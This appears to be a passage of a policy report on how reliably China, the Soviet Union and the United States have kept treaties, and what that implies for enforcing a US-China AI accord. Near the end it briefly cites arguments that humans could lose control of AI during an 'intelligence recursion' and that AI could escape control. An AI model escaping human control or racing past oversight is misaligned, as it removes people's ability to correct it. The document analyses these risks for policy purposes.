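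Beijing says that the security law restored order, that Hong Kong remains autonomous, and that Britain has no standing to complain. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman described the declaration as a historical document that no longer had practical significance, and Chinese officials argue that the promises about Hong Kong's way of life were China's own policy, not a commitment to Britain. This contradicts the treaty's text, in which both governments agree to implement its declarations. The new electoral system and the jailing of opponents are hard to reconcile with an unchanged way of life, even if the security law could be defended as a measure that any country might take.

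### Trade rulings, purchases and rare earths

China made thousands of detailed commitments when it joined the WTO in December 2001. It rewrote many laws and cut its average tariff from about 15% to about 10%. Other members have since brought dozens of complaints against it, and independent panels have decided many of them.

James Bacchus, a former chief judge of the WTO, and his colleagues at the Cato Institute examined those complaints in 2018. They found that China had taken some step to open its market in nearly every completed case. For example, China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it had limited their export with quotas and taxes. The WTO's judges ruled against these limits in 2014, and China had dropped them by May 2015.

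Other rulings brought slower results. In 2012 a panel found that China was wrongly keeping foreign companies out of its market for card payments. No foreign company got a licence to process payments in China's currency until 2020, when American Express received one. Timothy Webster, a legal scholar, used the phrase "paper compliance" for cases in which China changed the disputed rule without changing much in the market.

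American officials complain more broadly that China complies with individual rulings while its subsidies and state-owned companies undermine the system. The legal scholar Mark Wu argued in 2016 that WTO rules were not written for an economy in which the state, the Party and private companies are so closely connected. If so, some of the practices that anger other countries are not breaches. But China clearly broke its promise to report its subsidies. It did not report any local government subsidies until 2016, about 15 years after joining the WTO.

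The Phase One trade deal of January 2020 set numerical targets instead of general rules. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 level. Using official trade statistics from both countries, Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, found that China bought about 57% of the total it had promised, and none of the extra $200 billion. Farm products came closest to their target, at about 83%, while energy reached 37%.

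China pointed to the pandemic, which began just as the deal was signed. Boeing's best-selling airliner was also grounded for much of the period, so China could hardly buy it. Bown thought the targets had been unrealistic from the start. These are good reasons for some of the shortfall, but it was very large. China did carry out some lesser-known parts of the deal, such as opening its financial sector further to foreign companies. When the US opened an investigation into the deal in October 2025, China replied that it had scrupulously fulfilled its obligations.

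In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. In Geneva in May it agreed to suspend or remove such measures, but it kept the licence requirement and issued few licences. Trump said that China had "totally violated" the agreement, while Beijing accused him of breaking it first with new restrictions on chips. According to Chinese customs figures, magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. They recovered over the summer, after another round of talks in London.

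In October 2025, after the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced far wider controls. Trump and Xi then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The White House said China would also issue general licences that would in effect end its earlier controls, but Beijing mentioned only the October ones, which it did suspend. At the September 2026 summit, the two governments extended their truce by two months, and the White House was still seeking to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels", CBS News reported. Neither government has published a figure for those levels, so outsiders cannot tell how far short China is.

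### The cyber agreement of 2015

On the same visit to Washington in September 2015, Xi agreed with Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The US government had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking the year before.

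FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that the break-ins it attributed to groups in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. Customers hired FireEye to investigate intrusions, so it had good information, but only about those customers. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the criminal charges, publicity and Xi's reorganisation of the army may have mattered as much as his promise. FireEye also warned that the remaining hackers might have become harder to detect.

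By late 2018 American officials were saying China was violating the agreement. In December they charged two men with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave the hackers a way into clients in at least a dozen countries. Prosecutors said the men worked with China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Britain, Australia and others backed the accusation, which Beijing called a fabrication.

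Nobody has tried the two men, so that case remains an allegation. But in 2021 an American jury convicted an officer of the same ministry, Xu Yanjun, of trying to steal aircraft engine secrets. His methods included hacking and recruiting employees. An American court is not neutral between the two countries, but his lawyers could challenge the evidence. The army probably did less commercial hacking after 2015, with the more careful intelligence service taking over part of the work. Relations had also worsened by 2018, when the two countries were in a trade war and the threat of sanctions gave China less reason to hold back than before.

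### The forbidden gas from eastern China

The best-documented case involves the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It required developing countries, including China, to stop producing a gas called CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used the gas mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected annual emissions to fall slowly.

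In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain this, so somebody was probably making more of the gas. The measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia, but could not locate the source more precisely. A few weeks later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 in foam. The New York Times also found factories using it.

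Rigby, Park and colleagues then narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air blew over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no such change. The team used computer models and weather data to trace each plume backwards. The extra gas came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the surrounding area, as the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

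CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That accounted for 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The source of the rest is uncertain because large parts of the world have no monitoring stations close enough to detect emissions. The stations also could not identify which industry was responsible. The most likely reason for using CFC-11 is that it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well.

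Beijing questioned whether the illegal production its inspectors had found was large enough to explain the measurements, but it did not deny there was a problem. The environment ministry inspected foam makers across the country, and authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. China also promised tougher penalties and more monitoring of its own.

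Measurements from the same stations later showed that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the annual 7,200 tonnes emitted before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). Global emissions also dropped sharply. The timing suggests that the publicity and inspections worked, although nobody can separate their effects.

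The breach had lasted about five years before anyone announced it. No one has shown that the central government knew about the factories. It had little to gain from them, so it could stop the production without giving up anything it valued. Because of the foreign stations, it could not merely claim to have stopped.

### What the cases have in common

In *Beyond Compliance* (2007), the Australian scholar Ann Kent examined China's record in international bodies dealing with disarmament, finance, the environment and human rights. She distinguished formal steps, such as joining a treaty and submitting reports, from what China did in practice, and both from cooperation, meaning willingness to accept burdens so that a shared arrangement works. China's compliance generally improved the longer it took part, but its cooperation was more selective, and it resisted most where outsiders wanted a say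 in how it treated its own people. Her book and Medeiros's, also from 2007, were published before Xi came to power, so neither covers the cases in which China has been most defiant.

The table also includes those later cases. "Core interests" is Beijing's own term, which a 2011 government white paper defined to include sovereignty, territory, national security and the political system.

| Commitment | Best evidence | Terms | Outside checks | Cost to core interests | Record |
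|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO rulings | Tribunal | Precise | Strong | Low | Mostly carried out, some late |
| CFC-11 ban | Measurement | Precise | Strong near China's coast | Low | Broken by factories, then restored |
| Nuclear export pledge, 1996 | Rival's allegations | Fairly precise | Partial | Medium | Largely kept |
| Missile export pledges | Rival's allegations | Vague, later tighter | None | Medium | Mixed |
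| Chemical weapons ban | Inspections, rival's allegations | Precise, except on research | Strong at declared sites | Low | No proven breach |
| Biological weapons ban | Rival's allegations | Vague on research | None | Unclear | Doubtful, no proven breach |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Disputed measurement | Precise | Weak for small tests | High | Unproven allegation |
| Phase One purchases | Trade statistics | Precise | Strong | Low | Missed by a wide margin |
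| Rare-earth truce | Trade statistics, rival's allegations | Disputed | Partial | Medium | Partly kept |
| Cyber agreement | Company data, rival's allegations | Vague | Weak | Medium | Kept in part, then probably broken |
| Spratly statement | Satellite images | Vague | Strong | High | Broken in its plain meaning |
| South China Sea award | Tribunal | Precise | Strong | High | Rejected |
| Joint Declaration | China's own laws, Britain's allegation | Broad | None | High | Kept for two decades, then broken in large part |

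Precise terms help. The dispute over the M-11 became easier to resolve once both governments agreed to judge a missile by its inherent capability, whereas Xi's remark about the Spratlys was vague enough to be open to different readings. But precision did not secure compliance with the Phase One deal, which set targets in dollars, or with the South China Sea award.

Outside monitoring has a similar limit. Air samples from two other countries ended the CFC-11 dispute because China could not argue with them for long. Satellites provided equally good evidence of the guns in the Spratlys, but China kept them there. Monitoring lets other governments detect a breach, and it can embarrass a government that doesn't much want what it is doing, but it has not made China give up something it wanted badly.

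The threat to core interests fits China's record best. China rejected or abandoned its commitments over the South China Sea and Hong Kong when keeping them would have meant giving up control of territory or risking a challenge to the Party, regardless of the terms or monitoring. This explanation risks being circular, because it is easy to call an interest "core" after China has broken a promise to protect it. The 2011 definition of core interests reduces that risk because it predates every case marked "high" except the original promises on testing and Hong Kong. But the definition is so broad that Beijing could include frontier AI under national security, and a compute cap would then resemble the South China Sea award more than the ban on CFC-11.

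Compliance also depends on who has to act. In the CFC-11 case, Beijing had to police small workshops far from the capital, and local subsidies went unreported for 15 years partly because the central government had trouble collecting the information. The central government can act quickly when it decides to, as it did over rare-earth quotas in 2015. But blaming a company is also a convenient excuse, and in the ring-magnet case the company was state-owned. China's leading AI developers are few, large and well known to the authorities, so Beijing would find them easier to supervise than foam makers and would find it harder to claim ignorance of what they were doing.

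## How far does a country's record predict what it will do?

China has broken some agreements and carried out others, so its record can support almost any forecast about an AI accord. Suppose a country has signed 100 agreements. Ninety are easy to keep, and it breaks nine of those. The other ten threaten something it cares about deeply, and it breaks eight. It breaks 17% overall, but that is a bad forecast for any new agreement, because the risk is 10% for the first kind and 80% for the second. Anyone who predicts China's conduct on AI from its past has to decide which past agreements an AI accord would resemble.

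### Why states keep agreements

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom set out to break treaties. Negotiators spend years fitting a treaty to their country's interests, and officials then follow it out of routine. When a government falls short, it is usually because the wording was unclear, it lacked the means to comply, or the changes took longer than expected. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments do that, but one that promises to cut air pollution by 30% has to change how power stations and drivers behave, which takes laws, inspectors and money. A limit on training AI models would be closer to the pollution case, since private companies do most of the training.

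Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply. They ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their belief that states tend to comply is therefore an assumption, and so is the opposite belief, that states break their word whenever it suits them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that good compliance may only mean that the treaties were easy to keep. They imagine a school official who hears two orchestras make equally few mistakes, although one rehearses much less, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that this orchestra switched to simpler music. In the same way, governments avoid treaties they would struggle to keep. For example, the 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation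 Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. Its 1979 successor would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country answers cheating with two periods of higher tariffs. No threat, even a permanent return to high tariffs, can sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

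The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, also provides a case of deliberate cheating. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each about 20% larger than announced. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each, although the limit was 33,000. It claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight, so the American case also fits the argument about unclear wording.

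*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) gives statistical support to the suspicion that states promise what they already intend to do. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current business. An earlier study had found that countries that made this promise were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein studied up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 and found that much of the change came before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and from then on they behaved much like countries that had already signed. Once she accounted for unmeasured reasons for signing, the promise itself seemed to have little effect on restrictions.

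*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) disputes her result and argues that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and constrain them. The evidence comes from currency rules, where IMF staff encouraged countries to sign after they had lifted their restrictions, so it may not apply to weapons.

Still, the selection problem affects anyone who cites China's record as evidence that it would or would not comply. China joined the World Trade Organization because it wanted the trade, so its conduct there shows how it treats an agreement it wanted and is little evidence of how it would treat an AI cap it had accepted under pressure. Von Stein's findings also suggest watching what China does before it signs. If it began requiring its companies to report large training runs before any accord obliged it to, that would be better evidence than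 decades of trade disputes.

### More than one reputation

A country's breach of an agreement in one field is weak evidence of what it will do in another. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, give the example of a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then botches a website. A customer who has just met him might decide he can't be trusted with anything. A neighbour who has known him for years would stop trusting him with computers but still let him look after the house.

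Downs and Jones argue that states judge each other's breaches selectively. A breach should change expectations only about agreements that become harder to keep for the same reasons, and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. By this test, China's shortfall in buying American goods under the Phase One deal is almost no guide to how it would treat an AI accord. Its refusal to accept the South China Sea ruling is a better guide if Beijing comes to see AI as a matter of sovereignty and military security. The test is hard to apply because outsiders can't see how much a government values an agreement, and a government that plans to cheat has a strong reason to exaggerate it.

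### What the Soviet Union broke and what it kept

The Soviet record is as uneven as China's. Moscow helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while secretly expanding its germ weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

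Neither unclear treaty wording nor a lack of means to comply can explain a secret programme on that scale. The case is also an exception to the idea that states sign only treaties they intend to keep. The convention had no inspectors, so a state that planned to cheat lost nothing by signing.

The other proven breach was a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences so that the threat of retaliation would deter each country from attacking. It allowed large early-warning radars only at the edges of a country, facing outward, because one deep inland could help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk station was about 750 km from the nearest border. The United States spotted it in 1983 and immediately called it a violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

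Soviet planners wanted to close a gap in their warning system to the north-east, but using a permitted site near Norilsk would have meant building in terrible weather with no infrastructure. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, says that the defence minister and the General Staff chose the inland site mainly for economic reasons. They could claim that the station was for tracking objects in space. American hardliners saw preparations to fight a nuclear war, although a secret 1986 CIA report had identified the station's real purpose, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010).

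Moscow kept denying the breach for years, though a Communist Party arms specialist admitted it in an internal memo in December 1986. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a paper on getting American concessions in return for action on the radar. Demolition began in May 1990 to clear the way for a treaty cutting long-range weapons.

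The Soviet Union complied much better with other limits. Moscow stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1963, and it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) while American inspectors watched. Washington accused it of many other violations, but Chayes and Chayes judge that all except Krasnoyarsk were open to argument. Moscow complied most reliably where satellites or inspectors could count its weapons.

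A country that has complied with a treaty may later stop. In the 2010s Russia deployed a cruise missile that, according to the Obama and Trump administrations, the INF treaty prohibited. Russia denied violating the treaty. Arms Control Wonk suggests, as speculation, that Russian generals wanted back what Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had conceded.

### Leaving openly

The United States has more often left agreements than secretly broken them. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted to build missile defences against countries such as North Korea. No Russian violation forced the decision. In 2018 President Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's nuclear work in return for sanctions relief, although international inspectors kept reporting that Iran was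 within the limits. The deal was a political understanding with no withdrawal clause, so lawyers disagree about whether leaving it broke international law.

In November 2020 the United States also left the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The Defense Department said Russia kept violating the treaty, while a senior congressman argued that it provided stability and transparency. *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* presented both arguments to Americans in a survey experiment.

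The United States missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The original deadline was April 2007, and the country received the longest extension the convention allowed, to April 2012, but it did not finish until July 2023. Local opposition to incinerators and changes of method caused much of the delay. Inspectors followed the work throughout, so the breach was not secret, and it fits Chayes and Chayes's account well.

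As Chayes and Chayes point out, a withdrawal that follows a treaty's own terms is not a violation, though it may weaken what is left. The partner gets notice and can prepare, whereas after a secret breach it keeps restraining itself without knowing that the other side has stopped. Secret cheating is therefore the greater danger in most cases, but a partner has reason to fear withdrawal too. It may have given up years of work, or revealed its secrets, for an agreement that the other side can end when it likes.

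Withdrawing from an AI accord could be nearly as dangerous as cheating on it. The 1963 test ban requires three months' notice, about as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier example. Under an AI accord with the same terms, a country could lawfully buy chips and build data centres before or during the notice period, then start training the day it ended. The United States would gain most from leaving because it has far more chips.

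In the 1980s, the Soviet Union feared that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Shevardnadze offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar if both countries agreed not to leave the treaty for a set period. The department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* shows that American officials considered, as one solution, a statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty "but not commitment" to it. Washington was worried about a Soviet breach, and both countries' fears proved justified.

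Leaving a treaty does modest damage to a country's relations with the remaining members. Using treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt (2023) found in *Damaged Relations* that those members ratify 7 to 8% fewer treaties with the country after it leaves, while countries outside the treaty don't react. But withdrawal is common, and it doesn't always show bad faith. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, and finds that the countries most prone to leave are often committed cooperators such as Canada and Sweden.

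### Why Beijing might doubt Washington

Schmidt argues that states learn mainly from agreements they belonged to. If so, the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty should matter less to Beijing than the US withdrawal from the Iran deal, which China helped negotiate. China and the United States also formally joined the Paris climate agreement together in September 2016, and the United States has since left it twice.

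American law makes such reversals easy. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a president would probably make an AI accord on his own authority, and the next president could cancel it. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Perry World House (2026) lists polarised politics in Western democracies and strongman rule in authoritarian states among the things that could stop governments from negotiating or carrying out arms treaties.

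Wagman asks how China, for its part, would know that an American laboratory had not breached an accord by carrying on in secret. Journalists, courts and disgruntled employees would make such a breach harder to hide in the United States than in China, but the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress.

A government can also interpret its promises in its own favour. In the 1980s the Defense Department checked its missile-defence tests against its own classified rules, which no Soviet lawyer had seen, and declared that the tests complied with the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

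The United States, like China, has rejected the authority of international judges. *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* lists American withdrawals from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice under three presidents. The first, under Ronald Reagan, came after Nicaragua sued over American support for rebels, and Washington then ignored the court's ruling. China's rejection of the South China Sea award is therefore a better reason to expect any great power to resist a tribunal on security matters than to think China uniquely untrustworthy.

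### Treaties with an expected cheat

American governments often signed agreements with Moscow without believing it was honest. In his first press conference as president, in January 1981, Reagan said that Soviet leaders claimed the right "to lie, to cheat". Six years later he signed the INF treaty. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was still standing then, and in November 1988 a briefing paper for his successor still called it a "significant violation of a central element" of the ABM Treaty, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Washington nevertheless signed a treaty in 1991 that cut each side's long-range missiles and bombers by about 30%.

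These treaties were useful because they did not depend on trust. Inspectors visited factories and bases and watched missiles being destroyed, so the United States could expect to notice any cheating large enough to matter. If it had refused to deal with Moscow until the radar was gone, more than 1,800 Soviet missiles would have stayed in service longer.

Downs and colleagues reasonably object that the deep cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s came as the Soviet political system was collapsing. The agreements Washington reached with a confident Soviet Union, such as the test ban and SALT, required much less. The Cold War is therefore strong evidence that a country can make modest agreements with a rival it distrusts, but only weak evidence that it can make deep ones.

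### Which agreements would an AI accord resemble?

There is a fair case that China would keep an AI accord. Beijing would not sign one unless it saw some benefit, and Wagman points out that neither government gains from AI that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon. The accord would be reciprocal, so if China cheated, it would risk prompting the United States to speed up its own AI development. Breaches would be fairly easy to detect if the accord covered only the largest training runs, and Beijing could supervise its few leading developers.

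The opposite case starts from the biological weapons programme. A small AI project, like a germ laboratory, looks much like civilian work, and each side may suspect that the other is already cheating. Beijing could also come to treat frontier AI as one of its core interests. An accord that failed to define a training run could also invite countries to test its limits, as the ABM Treaty may have done. The treaty required radars to be on a country's "periphery" without giving a distance. The Soviet Union had put earlier radars up to 400 km inland without an American reaction, and some observers thought this encouraged it to build at Krasnoyarsk.

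Which case is stronger depends largely on what the accord requires.

| Accord | What a secret cheat gains | What the other side can see | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Little | Some unreported incidents | 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, mostly kept |
| Disclosure of large runs | A chance to surprise the rival | The largest sites | SALT launcher limits, mostly kept |
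| Cap | A better model than the rival may build | Large sites, but not the exact compute | Washington Naval Treaty, which several countries exceeded |
| Halt | A lead over everyone who has stopped | Activity at declared sites | Biological Weapons Convention, which Moscow broke in secret |

Each comparison rests on one case and could mislead. A complete shutdown of AI chips, for example, would be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons. But the table suggests that someone could reasonably expect China to keep a disclosure agreement and still doubt that it would keep a cap.

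A disclosure agreement would also give both countries a record on AI itself. Washington would learn more about Beijing's conduct on AI from a few years of honest reports, confirmed by inspectors, than from trade rulings, and Beijing would learn whether an American promise could survive a change of president. The record would be weaker evidence that either country would comply with a cap, because a government that reports its training runs honestly when it can build whatever it likes may behave differently once a cap limits what it can build.

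## What could make breaking an AI accord too costly?

If inspectors caught China or the United States training a forbidden model, the other government would still have to decide how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé thought arms control negotiators neglected this problem. In January 1961, while Washington and Moscow were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, he published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs. He argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

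*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists four things that might follow the detection of a violation. World opinion could turn against the violator, and the injured country could respond politically. It could also take military measures to get back to where it would have been without the agreement, or go further and leave the violator worse off. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected little from most of these. He thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short", sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and the injured country might not want to spoil its other business with the violator.

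Merely restoring the old balance would not deter much cheating either. A country gains if its cheating goes unnoticed, and if it is caught, it is no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that the injured country had to be willing to go further than restoring the balance, which meant spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

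Courts and police enforce ordinary contracts, but none can compel a great power. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the governments involved have accepted its authority. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action, but China and the United States can each veto any measure against themselves. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto for atomic weapons. Roberts hoped in 2001 that the major powers would use the Council against violators such as Iraq and North Korea. Under an AI accord, the likely violators would be the major powers themselves, so they would have to enforce it on each other.

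### When an agreement enforces itself

Two rivals can keep an agreement without a court if each expects to lose more later by cheating than it gains now. Suppose they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, a country gets R if both hold back, P if both race, and T if it cheats while the other holds back, with T > R > P. A breach takes k periods to detect, after which both countries race forever.

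The discount factor, d, measures how much a government cares about the future. If d is 0.9, it values a benefit in the next period at 90% of the same benefit now. A president who will soon leave office, or who doubts that the agreement will last, has a lower d. The condition for restraint takes three steps:

1. A country that always holds back gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total.
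2. A cheat gets T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d).
3. Holding back is at least as good as cheating when d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other side notices a breach after one period, d must be at least 0.50. If it takes four periods, d must be at least about 0.84, and if it takes twelve, about 0.94. Governments must therefore be much more patient when detection is slow.

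The threat in this model is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The injured government would want to carry it out. (If both countries like mutual restraint best, as in the stag hunt, T is smaller than R and the condition holds for any d. The only danger is then that one suspects the other.)

Racing permanently is a harsh response to an accusation that may be false. If inspectors had a 2% chance each month of wrongly accusing an honest country, the agreement would have only a 62% chance of lasting two years. A temporary punishment would do less damage, but it would have to last at least as long as the cheating. With these payoffs, the cheat gains 2 in each period before detection and loses 2 in each period of punishment, so even a very patient country would cheat if the punishment were shorter.

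### When a short lead ends the contest

All of this assumes that the game continues after the breach. If the side that cheats wins outright before anyone reacts, it goes unpunished, and restraint isn't worthwhile for it no matter how much it values future payoffs.

In practice, a side that cheated could not be sure of winning. The next table shows how likely an outright win must be for cheating to be worthwhile, if d is 0.9 and the other payoffs stay the same. In the first row, a winner keeps getting 5 in every period, and in the second it gets 20.

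| Value of an outright win | Breach detected after one period | Breach detected after four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per period | 44% | 24% |
| 20 per period | 9% | 5% |

People who believe, as Trump says, that "whoever wins SI wins" should expect an accord to fail unless cheating has almost no chance of succeeding, but those who expect leads to be temporary can accept slower and weaker enforcement.

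A cheat's chance of winning outright depends on breakout time, which is how long it needs to finish. The other side must detect the breach, decide what to do and do it before then. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, inspectors might need 60 days to make an accusation, which leaves 30 for a response. A penalty that takes six months to hurt would come too late to stop that run, but would have a better chance of stopping a secret data centre discovered during construction.

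### Five ways to respond

| Response | Who could use it | How fast it works | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming one's own programme | Both countries | Weeks, if chips and staff are ready | Restarts the race |
| Cutting off chips and equipment | The United States and its partners in the supply chain | Months to years | Speeds up China's own chip industry |
| Trade sanctions | Both countries, and others | Months or longer | Hurt the sender and invite retaliation |
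| Automatic penalties | Whoever the accord names | Days, or minutes if built into chips | Punish an innocent country after a false alarm |
| Sabotage or force | Both countries | Hours to weeks | Starts a war |

Resuming one's own programme after the other side cheats is what Iklé called a restorative measure, and it has the weakness he described, because the cheat keeps its head start. A country can resume quickly only if it has kept its chips and researchers ready, which would also let it cheat more quickly. The threat to resume is stronger when the United States makes it, because it has far more computing power than China.

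Sanctions have sometimes helped. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, thought they were instrumental in its decisions then. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. China also has a far larger economy and can retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Washington and Beijing already use tariffs and export limits in ordinary trade disputes, so each may see a new penalty as another move in the trade war. And a president who had just agreed to a trade truce might show the hesitation Iklé predicted and decide not to risk the truce over one training run.

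Other countries might not join in punishing a violation. Roberts points out that governments rarely punish cheating that doesn't threaten them, and that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's bomb. Other countries may also doubt the evidence of cheating. In the 1980s Washington accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Asia but failed to persuade many American allies, who trusted later American claims less. Roberts adds that governments can find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it.

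An automatic penalty leaves governments less room to hesitate. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise their return. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, the year after the United States left it, so even this penalty was delayed until governments chose to trigger it.

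An AI accord could release benefits in instalments. For example, the United States might let a fixed number of chips go to China each month, provided that inspectors had visited every site on their list. If China refused a visit, the next shipment would stop without requiring a vote or a complaint.

### Does China still need foreign chips?

An embargo works slowly because chips a country already owns keep running. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is therefore stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. AI chips typically last a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. A country that joined an accord, built up a chip industry and then left would be especially dangerous.

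China already makes enough AI chips to weaken the threat of an embargo as a deterrent to a single breach. By the American estimate, Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If each did as much useful work as an Nvidia H100, which is a generous assumption, they could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 145 days. An embargo announced after the breach would not stop that run. Chinese output has probably grown since 2025, but neither government's estimates are reliable, because Washington has an interest in making its export controls look effective and Beijing has an interest in making them look futile.

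Chip supply still matters over several years, because Nvidia sells far more chips than Huawei can make and Chinese factories lack ASML's most advanced machines. A long embargo would limit how many large training runs China could do and how quickly it could make them larger. These limits would matter a lot if AI progress is gradual, but little if a single training run could decide the race.

The United States has also lost some of this leverage, because it can't threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell to China. It would first have to supply more, which would also help China cheat. Renting computing power to Chinese companies in data centres outside China would reduce that problem, because the owner can end access in minutes and keep the chips. The American rule of November 2026 restricted this kind of rental. The rule may slow China down, but it leaves the United States with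 less to offer or take away.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a much faster response. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that a great power will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival dominate the world. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

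Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence, as the researchers define it, might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and that no rival could rely on its promise not to use them. The most likely route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Humans would also be most likely to lose control of AI during this process. Other states therefore have two reasons to stop a recursion, and they have the means, because frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to put underground, and most laboratories have poor security.

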